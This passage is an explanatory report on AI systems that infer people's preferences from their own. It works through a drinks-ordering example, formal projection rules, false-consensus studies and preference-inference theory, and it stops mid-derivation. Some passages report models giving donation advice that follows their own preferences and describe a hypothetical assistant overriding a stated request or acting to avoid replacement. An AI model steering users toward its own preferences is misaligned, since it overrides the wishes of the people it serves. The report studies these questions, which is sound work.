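# AI systems that infer what people want from their own preferences

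## What does it mean for an AI system to assume that people want what it wants?

Self-projection means that an AI system uses its own preferences to estimate what a person prefers. A system that acts for people nearly always has to estimate their preferences, because it rarely knows everything they want. People state only part of what they want, and their behaviour reveals only some of the rest. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives two reasons why behaviour is limited evidence. Many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, and behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people actually face, so it does not cover rare situations such as emergencies. A system can respond to this gap by asking the person, by consulting data about similar people, or by assuming that the person ranks the options as it does.

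### Tea, coffee and some vocabulary

Suppose an AI assistant in an office has to order drinks for two visitors, Ben and Dana. The café sells tea and coffee at the same price. The assistant ranks tea above coffee and knows almost nothing about either visitor. It orders two teas because it assumes they would choose as it would.

A preference here is a ranking of options. Ben prefers coffee to tea if he ranks coffee higher, whether from taste, habit or a doctor's advice. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The assistant's function is u_0, Ben's is u_1 and Dana's is u_2. If the café also sells water, and the assistant ranks tea first, water second and coffee last, then its function could be u_0(tea) = 2, u_0(water) = 1 and u_0(coffee) = 0. The values 100, 7 and −3 would work equally well, because only the order matters at this stage. The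 sizes of the gaps matter when comparing gambles or adding up several people's utilities. The assistant does not know u_1, so it uses u_0 instead. This substitution is self-projection, and its formal variants differ in how much of Ben's situation the assistant takes into account.

An outcome is Pareto-inferior when another feasible outcome is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. If both visitors prefer coffee, two teas are Pareto-inferior, since two coffees cost the same and each visitor likes them better. Suppose instead that Ben wants coffee and Dana wants tea. If the café sells drinks by the cup, two teas are still Pareto-inferior, because a coffee for Ben and a tea for Dana would be better for him and no worse for her. If the café sells only a shared pot, neither pot is Pareto-inferior, because switching from one to the other would help one visitor and hurt the other.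 Whether an outcome is Pareto-inferior therefore depends on what is feasible as well as on what people want. It also depends on whose preferences count, and the definition includes only people's preferences, not the assistant's. If the assistant's ranking counted too, two teas might not be Pareto-inferior even when both visitors prefer coffee, merely because the assistant ranks two teas higher.

### In what sense can software prefer tea?

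The claim that the assistant prefers tea to coffee can mean that it consistently favors tea in its choices or ratings, even though it drinks neither. If it keeps picking tea when offered the two drinks many times, in varying order and wording, it prefers tea in this minimal sense. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference" this way, for a disposition to choose one thing over another, and takes no position on whether AI systems have experiences or moral status.

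They applied the definition to 20 language models, which are programs trained on large bodies of text to produce text. Each trial offered a model two tasks or two questions, and the model had to start work on the one it picked. The researchers estimated that a model would typically choose its favourite type of question over its least favourite in about 97% of pairings. They also looked for cycles. A system that picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea has no ranking, so no utility function can represent its choices. On questions, cycles were rarer in models with greater general capability (a correlation of −0.67). Position bias, the habit of favouring an option for its position on the page, may explain part of this, because it was strongest in some weaker models. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions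 was still −0.60, but for a separate set of occupational tasks it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

Earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had claimed in *Utility Engineering* that language models have coherent value systems. Their evidence was stated preferences, meaning what a model reports it would prefer when its answer has no consequences. The study closest to the tea and coffee example is probably *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which had eight models choose between films. Rankings from separate runs correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 on average, where 1 means an identical order, and in the four larger models they were almost as consistent when the question was reworded. But when the models were asked which film to recommend to a general audience, the correlation fell to roughly 0.3. So a model can have one ranking of its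 own and produce a rather different one for the public, which means that self-projection is not an automatic consequence of having preferences.

There are two reasons to be careful even with the thin meaning. First, a model may have no preference between the options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer that two alternatives were equal or that the answer depended on circumstances. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave such neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A test that forces a choice may therefore make an assistant with no preference appear to prefer tea. Second, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that one model's repeated choices may mix several rankings. An assistant that picks tea seven times in ten may mildly prefer tea, or it may be switching between a ranking with tea on top and another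 with coffee on top, in which case it has no single u_0 to project. The drinks case assumes a single u_0, and somebody would have to check this for a particular model.

### Three things that self-projection resembles

The assistant may have ordered two cups of tea because it was guessing at the visitors' tastes, or because it was promoting its own preferred outcome without regard to people. The order alone doesn't show which, but telling the assistant that Ben prefers coffee can. A self-projecting system will change the order, because it was trying to serve Ben all along and no longer has to guess, while a system indifferent to him will order tea again.

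Real behaviour is harder to classify. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports experiments involving a bet between two charities, in which answers from Anthropic's Claude models were biased in favour of Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace. A model could show this bias without estimating anybody's wishes, so it looks more like the promotion of a favoured outcome. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found consistent preferences in five leading models under two methods of measurement. They then had the models advise simulated users, whose priorities agreed with the model's preferences in some cases and conflicted with them in others. All five models gave donation advice that followed their own preferences. This result alone does not show whether the models misjudged what the users wanted or steered them.

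A system can also override a preference that it knows. Suppose Ben asks for coffee, and the assistant brings tea because it is late and he has complained of sleeping badly. Gabriel's paper distinguishes several things an AI system might be built to follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and her interests, meaning what is objectively good for her. Gabriel thinks revealed preferences alone are an inadequate guide, because people want things that harm them, they want to restrict or hurt others, and those who have lived with deprivation may have learned to want little. An assistant that withholds Ben's coffee for reasons like these may or may not be justified, but it has not mistaken what he prefers. By contrast, an assistant that assumes Ben shares its preferences could be willing to defer to him and still bring him the wrong drink. Better information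 about what Ben wants would correct that mistake, but it would not help if the assistant had decided to disregard his preferences.

Self-projection can also be confused with anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to machines, as when a visitor believes that the assistant enjoys the smell of tea. Self-projection runs in the opposite direction, because it attributes the machine's ranking to a human. One can say that an assistant has preferences, in the thin sense, without sharing the visitor's belief.

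### The golden rule and the platinum rule

Like the assistant, people assume all the time that others want what they want. The golden rule seems to recommend this, since it asks us to treat others as we would wish to be treated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*, versions of the rule appear in Jewish, Christian and Confucian teaching, and its main use may be to interrupt self-absorption more than to dictate particular acts.

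The rule's wording is ambiguous, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out. The rule could mean considering what one would want if one were the other person, or what one would want as oneself in that person's position. A tea lover who imagines sitting in Ben's chair still wants tea, while Ben wants coffee. On the first reading, the rule means treating people as they would choose, and the encyclopedia argues that the obvious way to learn what they would choose is to ask them. When asking is impossible, predicting from what they have liked in the past is better than imagining what they want. Taking another person's role without consulting them is often paternalistic, and nothing in the exercise checks whether the result is right.

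The platinum rule, which an essay on the website Edge calls "variously attributed", is to treat others as they wish to be treated. Chochinov (2022), in *The Platinum Rule*, recommends it to doctors, though he thinks the golden rule leads to compassionate care in most instances. When a doctor and patient share values and priorities, the doctor can infer what the patient needs from what the doctor would want. The inference gets worse as their lives diverge. A healthy doctor who imagines being very old, dependent or disfigured may conclude that such a life is hardly worth prolonging when the patient does not think so.

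Chochinov's example is Bert, a religious man of 74 whose mouth cancer had returned after disfiguring surgery. An oncologist expected a quick and painful decline and suggested that Bert consider medical assistance in dying. Bert and his wife could not agree to this. Other doctors brought his pain under control and added immunotherapy, and six months later he was working in his garden and called his quality of life excellent. Chochinov suggests, though this is conjecture, that the oncologist had offered what he would have wanted for himself or his family. The good outcome was due in large part to a drug response that surprised everyone. But even without that response, Bert would not have wanted the suggestion, and the oncologist could have learned this beforehand by talking with him about his beliefs.

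The essay on Edge describes the same error on a larger scale. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, donors spent much of the relief money based on what they believed they would do in the victims' place. One campaign promoted hand washing to people who had no soap or running water. According to the essay, many humanitarians now think it is cheaper and more effective to give recipients what they say they need, which is usually money.

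An AI system can follow the platinum rule and still use self-projection. The platinum rule sets a standard of success, which is that Ben should get the drink he wants. An assistant that has never met Ben still has to estimate which drink that is, and self-projection is one way to do it. A system that fully accepts the rule could therefore order tea because its own ranking was the only evidence it had. Whether that is reasonable depends on how good the evidence is and how much trouble it would have been to get better evidence, for instance by asking.

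### Sympathy and empathy

In communication research, *Overcoming the Golden Rule* (Bennett, 1979) draws a related contrast between sympathy and empathy. It argues that the golden rule rests on an assumption of similarity, which leads to sympathy, in which we assume that others think and feel as we would in similar circumstances. Empathy starts from the assumption that people differ, and means imaginatively experiencing the world from another person's perspective. Sympathy ordinarily means something close to pity or kindness, but Bennett's sense requires neither, so a system with no feelings could be sympathetic in his sense.

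Shvo and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards Empathetic Planning*, applied the distinction to AI planning, the computation of a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their example is Alice, who has panic disorder and wants to get to work. The fastest route is a crowded bus, but she can't bring herself to board it, so she walks. A sympathetic assistant assumes that Alice shares its model of the world and recommends the crowded bus, which she is unable to take. An empathetic assistant reasons from her beliefs and her fear. It knows that another bus on a similar route is nearly empty, though Alice believes it is crowded, so its plan includes telling her about that bus. The plan combines her aversion with the assistant's better information about buses, whereas her own beliefs would have left walking as the best option.

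To test whether people notice the difference, Shvo and McIlraith showed 40 participants twelve short written scenarios with one kind of assistant or the other. On a five-point scale, participants gave the empathetic assistant an average of 4.21 for taking Alice's perspective and the sympathetic one 1.72. For the scenarios with an empathetic assistant, 82% agreed that they would find it helpful in Alice's place, but the paper doesn't include a matching figure for the sympathetic assistant. The study provides little information about how a machine could acquire the knowledge that empathy requires, because the researchers assumed from the start an accurate picture of Alice's preferences, which the assistant in the drinks case lacks.

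The vocabulary in this area is not settled. Shvo and McIlraith use "projection" for the step in which the assistant reasons from Alice's beliefs, which is nearly the reverse of self-projection. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) calls an agent "empathic" if it assumes another's rewards are like its own, which Bennett would have called sympathy. Shvo and McIlraith's sympathetic assistant also gets more wrong than a self-projecting assistant has to, because it attributes its whole model of the world to Alice, whereas self-projection concerns only the ranking of options. The office assistant may know that Ben has not seen the menu and still be mistaken about what he would pick from it.

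When is a system's own preference ranking good evidence about a stranger's? Does relying on it leave everyone worse off than necessary, or produce conflicting verdicts when several people have to share resources? Do current language models and systems trained on human feedback show the same faults, and what could a system do instead?

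## How can self-projection be written as a formal rule?

The notation from the drinks case extends to any number of people. If a system serves people numbered 1 to n, then u_i is the utility function of person i, and û_i, with a hat to mark an estimate, is what the system takes u_i to be. The functions apply to states of the world. A state x covers everything that anyone involved might care about, including who gets which drink. A policy is a rule for picking one of the feasible states, and the policy of interest here picks the state with the largest total

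û_1(x) + û_2(x) + … + û_n(x).

This policy is benevolent in the narrow sense that the system's own utility, u_0, is not one of the terms, so u_0 can influence the choice only through the estimates.

Adding utilities makes sense only on a common scale, so let each utility function run from 0 for the worst feasible state to 1 for the best. This scale is a convention, not a finding about people. As Mongin points out in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001), stretching one person's utility scale doesn't misrepresent that person's preferences, but it changes how much the person counts in the sum.

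The term "self-projection" already has other uses. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) uses it for people who expect an AI system to choose as they would, which is projection in the opposite direction. In *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), it means an agent's estimate of how its own beliefs look to somebody else. No published paper appears to define "self-projection policies" by name, so the three definitions below and the short derivations from them are this report's own, although two of the definitions closely resemble published ones.

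### Outcome projection

The simplest variant assumes that each person ranks states of the world exactly as the system does:

û_i(x) = u_0(x) for every person i.

Suppose the assistant wants the café to serve as much tea as possible, so u_0 is 1 for two teas, ½ for one tea and one coffee, and 0 for two coffees. It attributes these numbers to both Ben and Dana. The totals are 2, 1 and 0, so it orders two teas.

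Each of the n terms in the sum equals u_0(x), so the sum is n × u_0(x). Multiplying by a positive number never changes which state ranks highest, so a benevolent outcome projector chooses exactly as a system pursuing its own goals would, from any menu and for any number of people. This remains true if some people get more weight than others, as long as all the weights are positive. It also remains true when the system is uncertain what an order will lead to, because expected utilities scale in the same way.

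So nobody can tell the two systems apart by watching them choose without evidence about what people want, no matter how long they watch, how many visitors there are or how long the menu is. Only the systems' responses to such evidence can distinguish them. Evidence that Ben prefers coffee can change û_1, but a system that maximises u_0 has no û_1 to revise.

A benevolent system that keeps û_i equal to u_0 whatever it learns will always behave like the self-interested one. A self-interested system may also have its own reasons to respond to evidence. If visitors complain about wrong drinks, and complaints might lead the office to replace the assistant, it has a motive to bring Ben his coffee. A changed order is therefore better evidence of benevolence when the visitors' reactions don't affect anything the system wants.

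### Place-swapping projection

Outcome projection gives absurd results when a system cares about its own share. Suppose the café has one tea left and plenty of coffee, and the assistant also gets a drink and cares only about that drink being tea. An outcome projector concludes that Ben and Dana both want the assistant to have the tea.

Place-swapping projection avoids this by asking what the system would want in each person's position. Write σ_i(x) for the state x after the system and person i have traded positions. Then

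û_i(x) = u_0(σ_i(x)).

When Ben has the tea, the assistant would have tea in Ben's position, so û_1 is 1, and coffee in Dana's position, so û_2 is 0. The estimates for all three allocations are as follows.

| Who gets the tea | Outcome projection: û_1 + û_2 | Place-swapping projection: û_1 + û_2 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Ben | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Dana | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

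The outcome projector keeps the tea, and the place-swapper gives it away. So place-swapping is not equivalent to maximising the system's own goals, at least here. The two are equivalent if the system's preferences ignore who holds which position. For example, an assistant that cares only about how many teas the café serves values an outcome the same before and after any swap of places, so the two variants coincide. The place-swapper may still be wrong about what the visitors want, since giving away the last tea benefits nobody if both prefer coffee.

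Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, published a rule of this type. Hewson defines kindness as a motivation to maximise another individual's reward, where reward is the number that a learning system tries to make large. A kind model would have to know the person's reward function and predict the person's behaviour, and it can do neither directly. The paper's second and third equations fill both gaps from the model itself. With i for the person and j for the model, and with the time indices left out, they are

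R_i(a_i | s_i) ≈ R_j(ā_i | s̄_i)

π_i(s_i) ≈ π_j(s_i).

R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and π is the policy, which turns a state into an action. The bars mark a switch of perspective, after which the model treats the person's situation as its own. The first equation therefore expresses place-swapping in different notation. In a conversation, the model can make the switch just by swapping the names attached to the messages. The second equation goes beyond self-projection because it covers what people do as well as what they want. Someone with the same tastes as the model could still act differently, for instance because they know less.

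Hewson's model projects its training reward, which includes a score for how well its replies win human approval. In effect, it estimates part of how well things are going for a person by how much approval the person's next message would earn if the model had written it. People may not want what this reward measures. Hewson concedes that the model has to assume others want what it wants, and that this will be far from true whatever motivations its designers give it. His objective also covers one person at a time, so it doesn't sum over people and, as he notes, ignores harm to third parties.

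*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) applies the same substitution to artificial agents that can see what others do but not how much reward they get. Each agent learns a function f that predicts its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then feeds another agent's observations and action into f. The result estimates the reward the first agent would have received in the other's place, which can approximate the other's actual reward if all agents have the same reward function.

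An agent with limited experience can misjudge another agent's reward even when their reward functions are identical. Mohamed and colleagues note that the other agent's experience has to include the rewarded event and resemble something the first agent has been through. In one of their test games, an agent that spends all its time cleaning a river may stop encountering the reward for eating apples and so lose the basis for judging what apples are worth to others. Their agents also differ from the policy defined above because their objective includes their own reward as well as the estimates for others.

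### What belongs to a position?

Place-swapping is ambiguous in the same way as the golden rule, because Ben's position may or may not include his taste for coffee. Welfare economists have discussed this ambiguity in an argument that William Vickrey published in 1945 and John Harsanyi published independently in 1953. In the argument, an observer compares ways of distributing income without knowing which place in society will be theirs. If every place is equally likely and the observer follows the standard theory of choice under risk, they will rank distributions by average utility. According to Mongin, Vickrey's observer takes on another person's income but judges it by the observer's own tastes, which corresponds to place-swapping projection. From 1955 onwards, Harsanyi's observer also takes on the person's attitudes and tastes.

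Mongin writes (x, j) for being in state x in the position of person j. Under an axiom called Consideration of Others, the observer ranks (x, j) above (y, j) if and only if j prefers x to y. If the assistant adopts this axiom, it must rank tea and coffee in Ben's position exactly as Ben does. û_1 then no longer depends on the assistant's own liking for tea, and the assistant has to estimate Ben's preferences from evidence about him. This is ordinary preference inference, without any self-projection.

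The economist Amartya Sen gives an example, which Mongin discusses, of a devout Muslim and a devout Hindu who both eat pork in one outcome and both eat beef in the other. A system that prefers pork, and imagines itself in each person's circumstances without adopting their religious commitments, will conclude that both prefer pork. If it also adopts those commitments, it will rank beef higher in the Muslim's position and pork higher in the Hindu's, whatever its own ranking.

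An observer may not be able to take on another person's tastes completely. Adler, who revised Harsanyi's account in 2014, objects that the original ignores the limits of personal identity, because an observer may be unable to acquire some of a person's attributes without becoming someone else. On Mongin's reading, Harsanyi can reply that the observer only needs to work out, from the causes of the person's preferences, what anyone under the same influences would want, and can do this without becoming that person. This reply seems to suit a machine better than a human being, though Mongin calls the psychological knowledge it requires an extraordinary assumption.

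Even after adopting Consideration of Others, a system can still project its own preferences when it compares how much an outcome matters to different people. Suppose the café sells only a shared pot, and the assistant knows that Ben prefers coffee and Dana prefers tea. The axiom determines how the assistant ranks the drinks for each visitor, but not whether the wrong drink is worse for Ben than for Dana. Mongin argues that even perfectly informed observers may disagree about such comparisons. In his adaptation of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich, worried banker would rather be the poor, lighthearted shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be the banker, though each understands the other's life. Without a further axiom that makes all observers agree, each observer ends up with their own sum of people's utilities. A system could therefore know everyone's tastes and still let its own preferences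 decide whose tastes weigh more. The 0-to-1 scale prevents this only by stipulating how different people's preferences compare.

### Partial projection

A system usually has some evidence about a person, and it need not choose between that evidence and its own preferences. Partial projection averages them:

û_i(x) = w × u_0(x) + (1 − w) × e_i(x).

Here e_i is an estimate based only on evidence about person i, and the projection weight w lies between 0 and 1. The rule is outcome projection when w = 1 and involves no projection when w = 0. If the system's preferences depend on its own share, the rule can use the place-swapped value u_0(σ_i(x)) instead of u_0(x).

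Suppose Ben is the only visitor, and past orders suggest an 80% chance that he prefers coffee. Then e_1 is 0.8 for coffee and 0.2 for tea, while u_0 is 0 for coffee and 1 for tea. At w = 0.2, the weighted averages are 0.64 for coffee and 0.36 for tea, so the assistant brings coffee. At w = 0.4, they are 0.48 and 0.52, so it brings tea. The assistant switches from coffee to tea when w passes 0.375. The common scale matters here too, because if u_0 ran from 0 to 100, the assistant would bring tea at any w above about 0.006.

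Now let fifty visitors share one urn, each with the same 80% chance of preferring coffee. The threshold is still 0.375. One might expect fifty people to outweigh one assistant, but the assistant counts its own taste once for every visitor. In general, dividing the total by n gives

w × u_0(x) + (1 − w) × (the average of the e_i(x)).

A partial projector with weight w therefore makes the same choices as a system that gives weight w to its own goals and 1 − w to people's estimated utilities. Outcome projection is the extreme case where w = 1, so the system gives weight only to its own goals.

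The projection weight w does not measure selfishness. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* uses a separate parameter, β, to set how much weight an agent gives its own value relative to the value it expects another agent to get. The agent estimates the other's value by place-swapping, so even with β = 0, when it cares only about the other agent, it judges the other's situation entirely by its own standards. A system that wants to serve Ben has reason to lower w as it learns more about him, but not to change β. The paper suggests that projection could serve as a starting assumption about an unfamiliar kind of agent, combined with methods that learn the agent's actual rewards.

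Economists use a similar formula to model how people misjudge each other's tastes. In *Quality is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato (2024) assume that person i perceives person j's taste as α × (i's own taste) + (1 − α) × (j's true taste). They adapted this from a model of how people misjudge their own future tastes. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) applies that older model to workers who expect to feel about later work much as they feel now. Both models include the true taste in the average, so any α above 0 makes the estimate worse. Partial projection instead averages two imperfect sources, so some weight on u_0 may improve the estimate if the system and the person are enough alike. The formula of He and colleagues is closer to partial projection in this respect, since it averages a person's own choice with the average person's choice, plus an allowance for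 the AI's bias.

Partial projection also requires the system to keep its own tastes out of e_i, which can be difficult. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato describe Inês, who loves exercise, and Peter, who does not. Both read how many people have joined a new fitness programme. Inês expects others to be as keen as she is, so she finds the number disappointing and concludes that the programme is poor. Peter finds the same number impressive. The assistant could make Inês's mistake when Ben leaves his tea half finished. If it assumes that he likes tea, it may conclude that the café brewed it badly and order him tea from somewhere else.

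## When are a system's own preferences good evidence about people?

Suppose the office assistant has watched Ben order coffee every morning for a year. Its own preferences may still be useful, because Ben's orders show what he likes only if he usually orders what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer always needs some assumption like this, however much behaviour it has seen (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017).

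One model of a person has two components. A reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so the planner contains all the person's skill, bias and habit. The observer can learn π and must infer p and R from it. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to define a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

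Ben orders coffee every morning. He may like coffee and choose well, hate coffee and reliably pick whatever he likes least, or have no preference and order it out of habit. All three accounts predict the same order, so watching him for another year will not separate them. The problem remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The observer also has no safe way to act on Ben's behalf, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

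Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Turning "likes coffee and chooses well" into "hates coffee and chooses badly" takes only two minus signs, so these descriptions are about equally long. An observer that already has a program for Ben's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to describe a man who wants nothing and behaves the same way. A realistic description is probably longer, because it must specify where Ben's choices go wrong and by how much. For example, it would have to include the bias known as anchoring and how its strength varies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods,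 and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic descriptions are longer but do not prove it, and their argument assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short.

This result means that behaviour alone cannot refute outcome projection. An assistant that holds û_1 equal to u_0, and revises only its estimate of Ben's planner, can explain a year of coffee orders as mistakes by someone who wants tea. Ben's orders count against the projection only if the assistant also assumes that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. The assistant can therefore use its own preferences as a starting guess about Ben's, but it still needs an assumption about his competence.

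### Reading others by oneself

The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. In later online discussions, Armstrong suggested that these assumptions arise because people use the same mental machinery to interpret themselves and others, and this machinery differs little from person to person. Dana's interpretation of Ben's motives therefore tends to match Ben's own. Similarly, almost everybody regards anchoring as a bias, not as a real wish to pay according to one's social security number. Armstrong proposes assuming that such shared interpretations are roughly correct.

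He accepts that the agreement is imperfect, varies between cultures, and holds best in familiar situations. The same mental process also leads people to wrongly attribute motives to the weather or the stock market. He expects that humans and aliens would misread each other's motives no matter how much information they had. A machine that interpreted people by consulting its own preferences would presumably misread them too, unless its designers had made it resemble people in the relevant ways.

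One critic replied that an observer needs no special machinery to learn what people want. If a new factory worker hears a colleague say that a machine is "flooping", the worker can learn what the word means from repeated examples, though borderline cases remain. Aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, by building a model that predicts human behaviour and then finding what the labelled examples have in common. The more examples they had, the less their own habits of thought would matter. Armstrong answered that a motive is an interpretation that an observer places on behaviour, not something that exists in the world as a doorknob does.

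If Armstrong is right about motives, someone still has to supply the labels, and in the critic's proposal people supply them. The system then gets the human assumption through the data. It would not need human tastes of its own to learn from the labels, which favours collecting people's judgements over projecting its own preferences.

Another critic doubted Armstrong's plan to locate people's preferences in the mental judgements of better and worse they make as they picture a situation. When Dana imagines what Ben wants, her mind also contains a model of Ben's likes and dislikes. An observer would need a rule for telling which likes are Dana's own, and neuroscience does not supply one. The critic still said Armstrong's approach to learning human values looked the most promising at the time.

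### A sample of one

Even without shared machinery, one's own choice can be statistical evidence about other people. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this argument in 1989, and Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain it with an urn of 100 chips, each blue or red. Every mixture from no blue chips to 100 is equally likely at first, so each of the 101 mixtures has a probability of about 0.0099, and the chance of drawing blue is one half. Now somebody draws a blue chip. Bayes's rule multiplies each mixture's probability by its share of blue chips and divides the result by one half, so mostly blue mixtures become more probable and mostly red ones less probable. The mixture with 80 blue chips rises to 0.0099 × 0.8 / 0.5, or about 0.0158, and the all-red mixture falls to zero. Averaging over the revised probabilities gives a chance of about 0.67 that another draw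 is blue. For a large population, after k blue chips in n draws, the estimate is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

A person's own preference is a sample of one. If Dana knows nothing about other people's tastes and finds that she prefers tea, she should estimate that two thirds of people share her preference. Dawes (1999) argued more generally that, because correlation is symmetric, people can infer how common something is from a single case, including their own.

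The weight of Dana's own preference falls quickly as she observes other people. If she has seen m others choose, and j of them chose tea, her estimate becomes (j + 2) / (m + 3). Her own preference has weight 1/(m + 3), the same as any other person's. That weight is one third when she has seen nobody else, one tenth after seven people and one hundredth after 97. If she has seen seven people and all chose coffee, she should estimate that 20% of people prefer tea, while a coffee drinker with the same evidence should estimate 10%.

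This reasoning works only if Dana's taste and other people's have a common source. The economist Vanberg, in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, argues that people can assume a common source because they share tastes, and ideas about appropriate behaviour, with others of their species and culture. Somebody who tries an unfamiliar food can treat their own reaction as evidence of how others will react. Vanberg agrees that people with minority tastes should learn to stop doing this in situations they meet repeatedly, but argues that in a new situation they may reasonably start by assuming that their reaction is the common one.

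The office assistant is not a person, so it cannot simply count itself as one more member of the population. This report's own calculation assumes that the assistant's taste copies that of a randomly chosen person with probability λ, and that a coin toss decides it otherwise. Starting from the same uniform prior, an assistant that prefers tea should estimate that a share 1/2 + λ/6 of people prefer tea. This estimate equals Dawes's two thirds when λ = 1 and falls to one half when λ = 0, because the assistant's preference is then no evidence about people's preferences.

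A model trained on human writing may lie between these extremes, but it cannot estimate λ from its own preferences alone. It has to compare its choices with people's, which gives it direct evidence about people. The comparison could still justify projecting the model's preferences onto people for new questions, if its past agreement with people carries over to those questions.

### How much weight do people give themselves?

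Psychologists studied this inference as an error before Dawes defended it. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed estimated, on average, that 62.2% of their peers would agree too, while the 32 who refused estimated 33.0%. Another 104 students only imagined the request, and their estimates were similar, averaging 61.4% among those who said they would agree and 30.4% among those who said they would refuse.

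Their other two studies covered more ordinary choices. In one, 320 students each read one of four stories, such as being asked to appear in a supermarket commercial. Averaged over the stories, students who would take a given option estimated that 65.7% of their peers would do the same, while those who would not take it estimated 48.5%. In the other, another 80 students described themselves on 34 usable items. On 32 of these, students who placed themselves in a category thought it more common than the other students did. For example, students who preferred brown bread to white estimated that 52.5% of students did too, while those who preferred white estimated that 37.4% preferred brown. The effect was weak for everyday activities such as playing tennis.

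These gaps alone don't show a mistake, because estimates of 62% and 33% are close to the two thirds and one third that Dawes's rule gives for someone who knows only their own choice. But students know things about other students, so they should probably have given their own choices less weight.

Krueger and Clement tested directly whether people give their own answers too much weight. They asked 97 students whether criticism or scolding hurt them terribly, and told each of them how a randomly selected student had supposedly answered. Statistically, the stranger's answer should count as much as one's own. But a student's own answer shifted their estimate of how common agreement was by 21.2 percentage points, while the stranger's shifted it by only 9.5. In another experiment, students learned that 20 other people had all agreed to wear the sandwich board. Under Dawes's rule, this should have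 reduced the effect of a student's own choice to about four points, but they still found bias.

In an experiment with 122 students and 40 personality statements, students tended to overestimate how many people shared their answers. Neither explaining this bias to them, nor showing them the true percentage after each estimate, nor doing both significantly reduced it. Vanberg predicts that the effect should disappear when people repeat a game and learn how others behave. The experiment does not quite test this, because each true percentage concerned a different statement. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the effect is larger for people whose answers put them in a minority, so the people whose preferences are the poorest guide to others may rely on them too much.

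Using oneself as a standard for treating others need not involve this error. *Role-Reversal Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Ju and Li, 2018) reports an experiment at the University of York in which 300 students played an ultimatum game over £7. A proposer offers a split of the money, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. Each student played both roles against different people, without knowing beforehand that the roles would change. Offers had to be in whole pounds, so nobody could split the money evenly. The researchers counted students as following the golden rule if, as responders, they always accepted the amount they had offered as proposers.

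Half of the students responded to actual offers. Of the 128 in this group who received an offer equal to their own, 119 (93.0%) always accepted it. The other half decided which amounts they would accept without seeing the actual offers, and 72.7% of them were consistent. Across both groups, 82.0% were consistent. The "about 93 per cent" in the University of York's *Follow the Golden Rule* (2019) therefore covers only the group that saw actual offers.

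Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that following the rule does not require projection. A student can refuse to make an offer she would reject herself and still believe that others would accept it. Projection concerns what she believes others would accept, and the researchers found only mild and inconclusive evidence of it. Students who followed the rule also earned more, £6.38 on average per pair of decisions against £5.77 in the group that saw actual offers. Their own standards may have been a useful guide because the responders were so alike. In that group, responders accepted most offers of £3 or more. All were students at one British university, so the experiment does not show how well the rule would work between people, or between people and machines, with very different standards.

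### When does partial projection reduce error?

Dawes's rule estimates how common a preference is. To estimate what one person wants, suppose that Ben's ideal amount of sugar is b spoonfuls, and that he ranks other amounts by how close they come to it. The assistant's own ideal is a. Evidence about Ben gives an estimate e that is correct on average and has sampling variance s, the average squared error caused by chance. Partial projection with weight w estimates wa + (1 − w)e, so its error is

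w(a − b) + (1 − w)(e − b).

Write d² for (a − b)², the squared distance between the assistant and Ben. Because e − b averages zero, squaring the error and taking the average leaves

w²d² + (1 − w)²s.

Without projection the expected squared error is s. Projection is therefore an improvement when w²d² + (1 − w)²s < s, which rearranges to

d² < s(2 − w)/w.

This derivation is the report's own, though it uses only standard statistics. With w = 0.5 and s = 1, the limit on d² is 3, so an assistant that gives its own taste half the weight does better than one that ignores its own taste, but only if Ben's ideal is within about 1.7 spoonfuls of the assistant's. At w = 0.1 the limit rises to 19, or about 4.4 spoonfuls, so a little projection is safe over a much wider range. The best weight is s/(s + d²), but the assistant cannot calculate it without knowing how far its ideal is from Ben's.

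A fixed weight also becomes harmful as evidence accumulates. Suppose Ben's ideal differs from the assistant's by one spoonful, and each independent observation of him has a variance of 1. The average of n observations then has a variance of 1/n.

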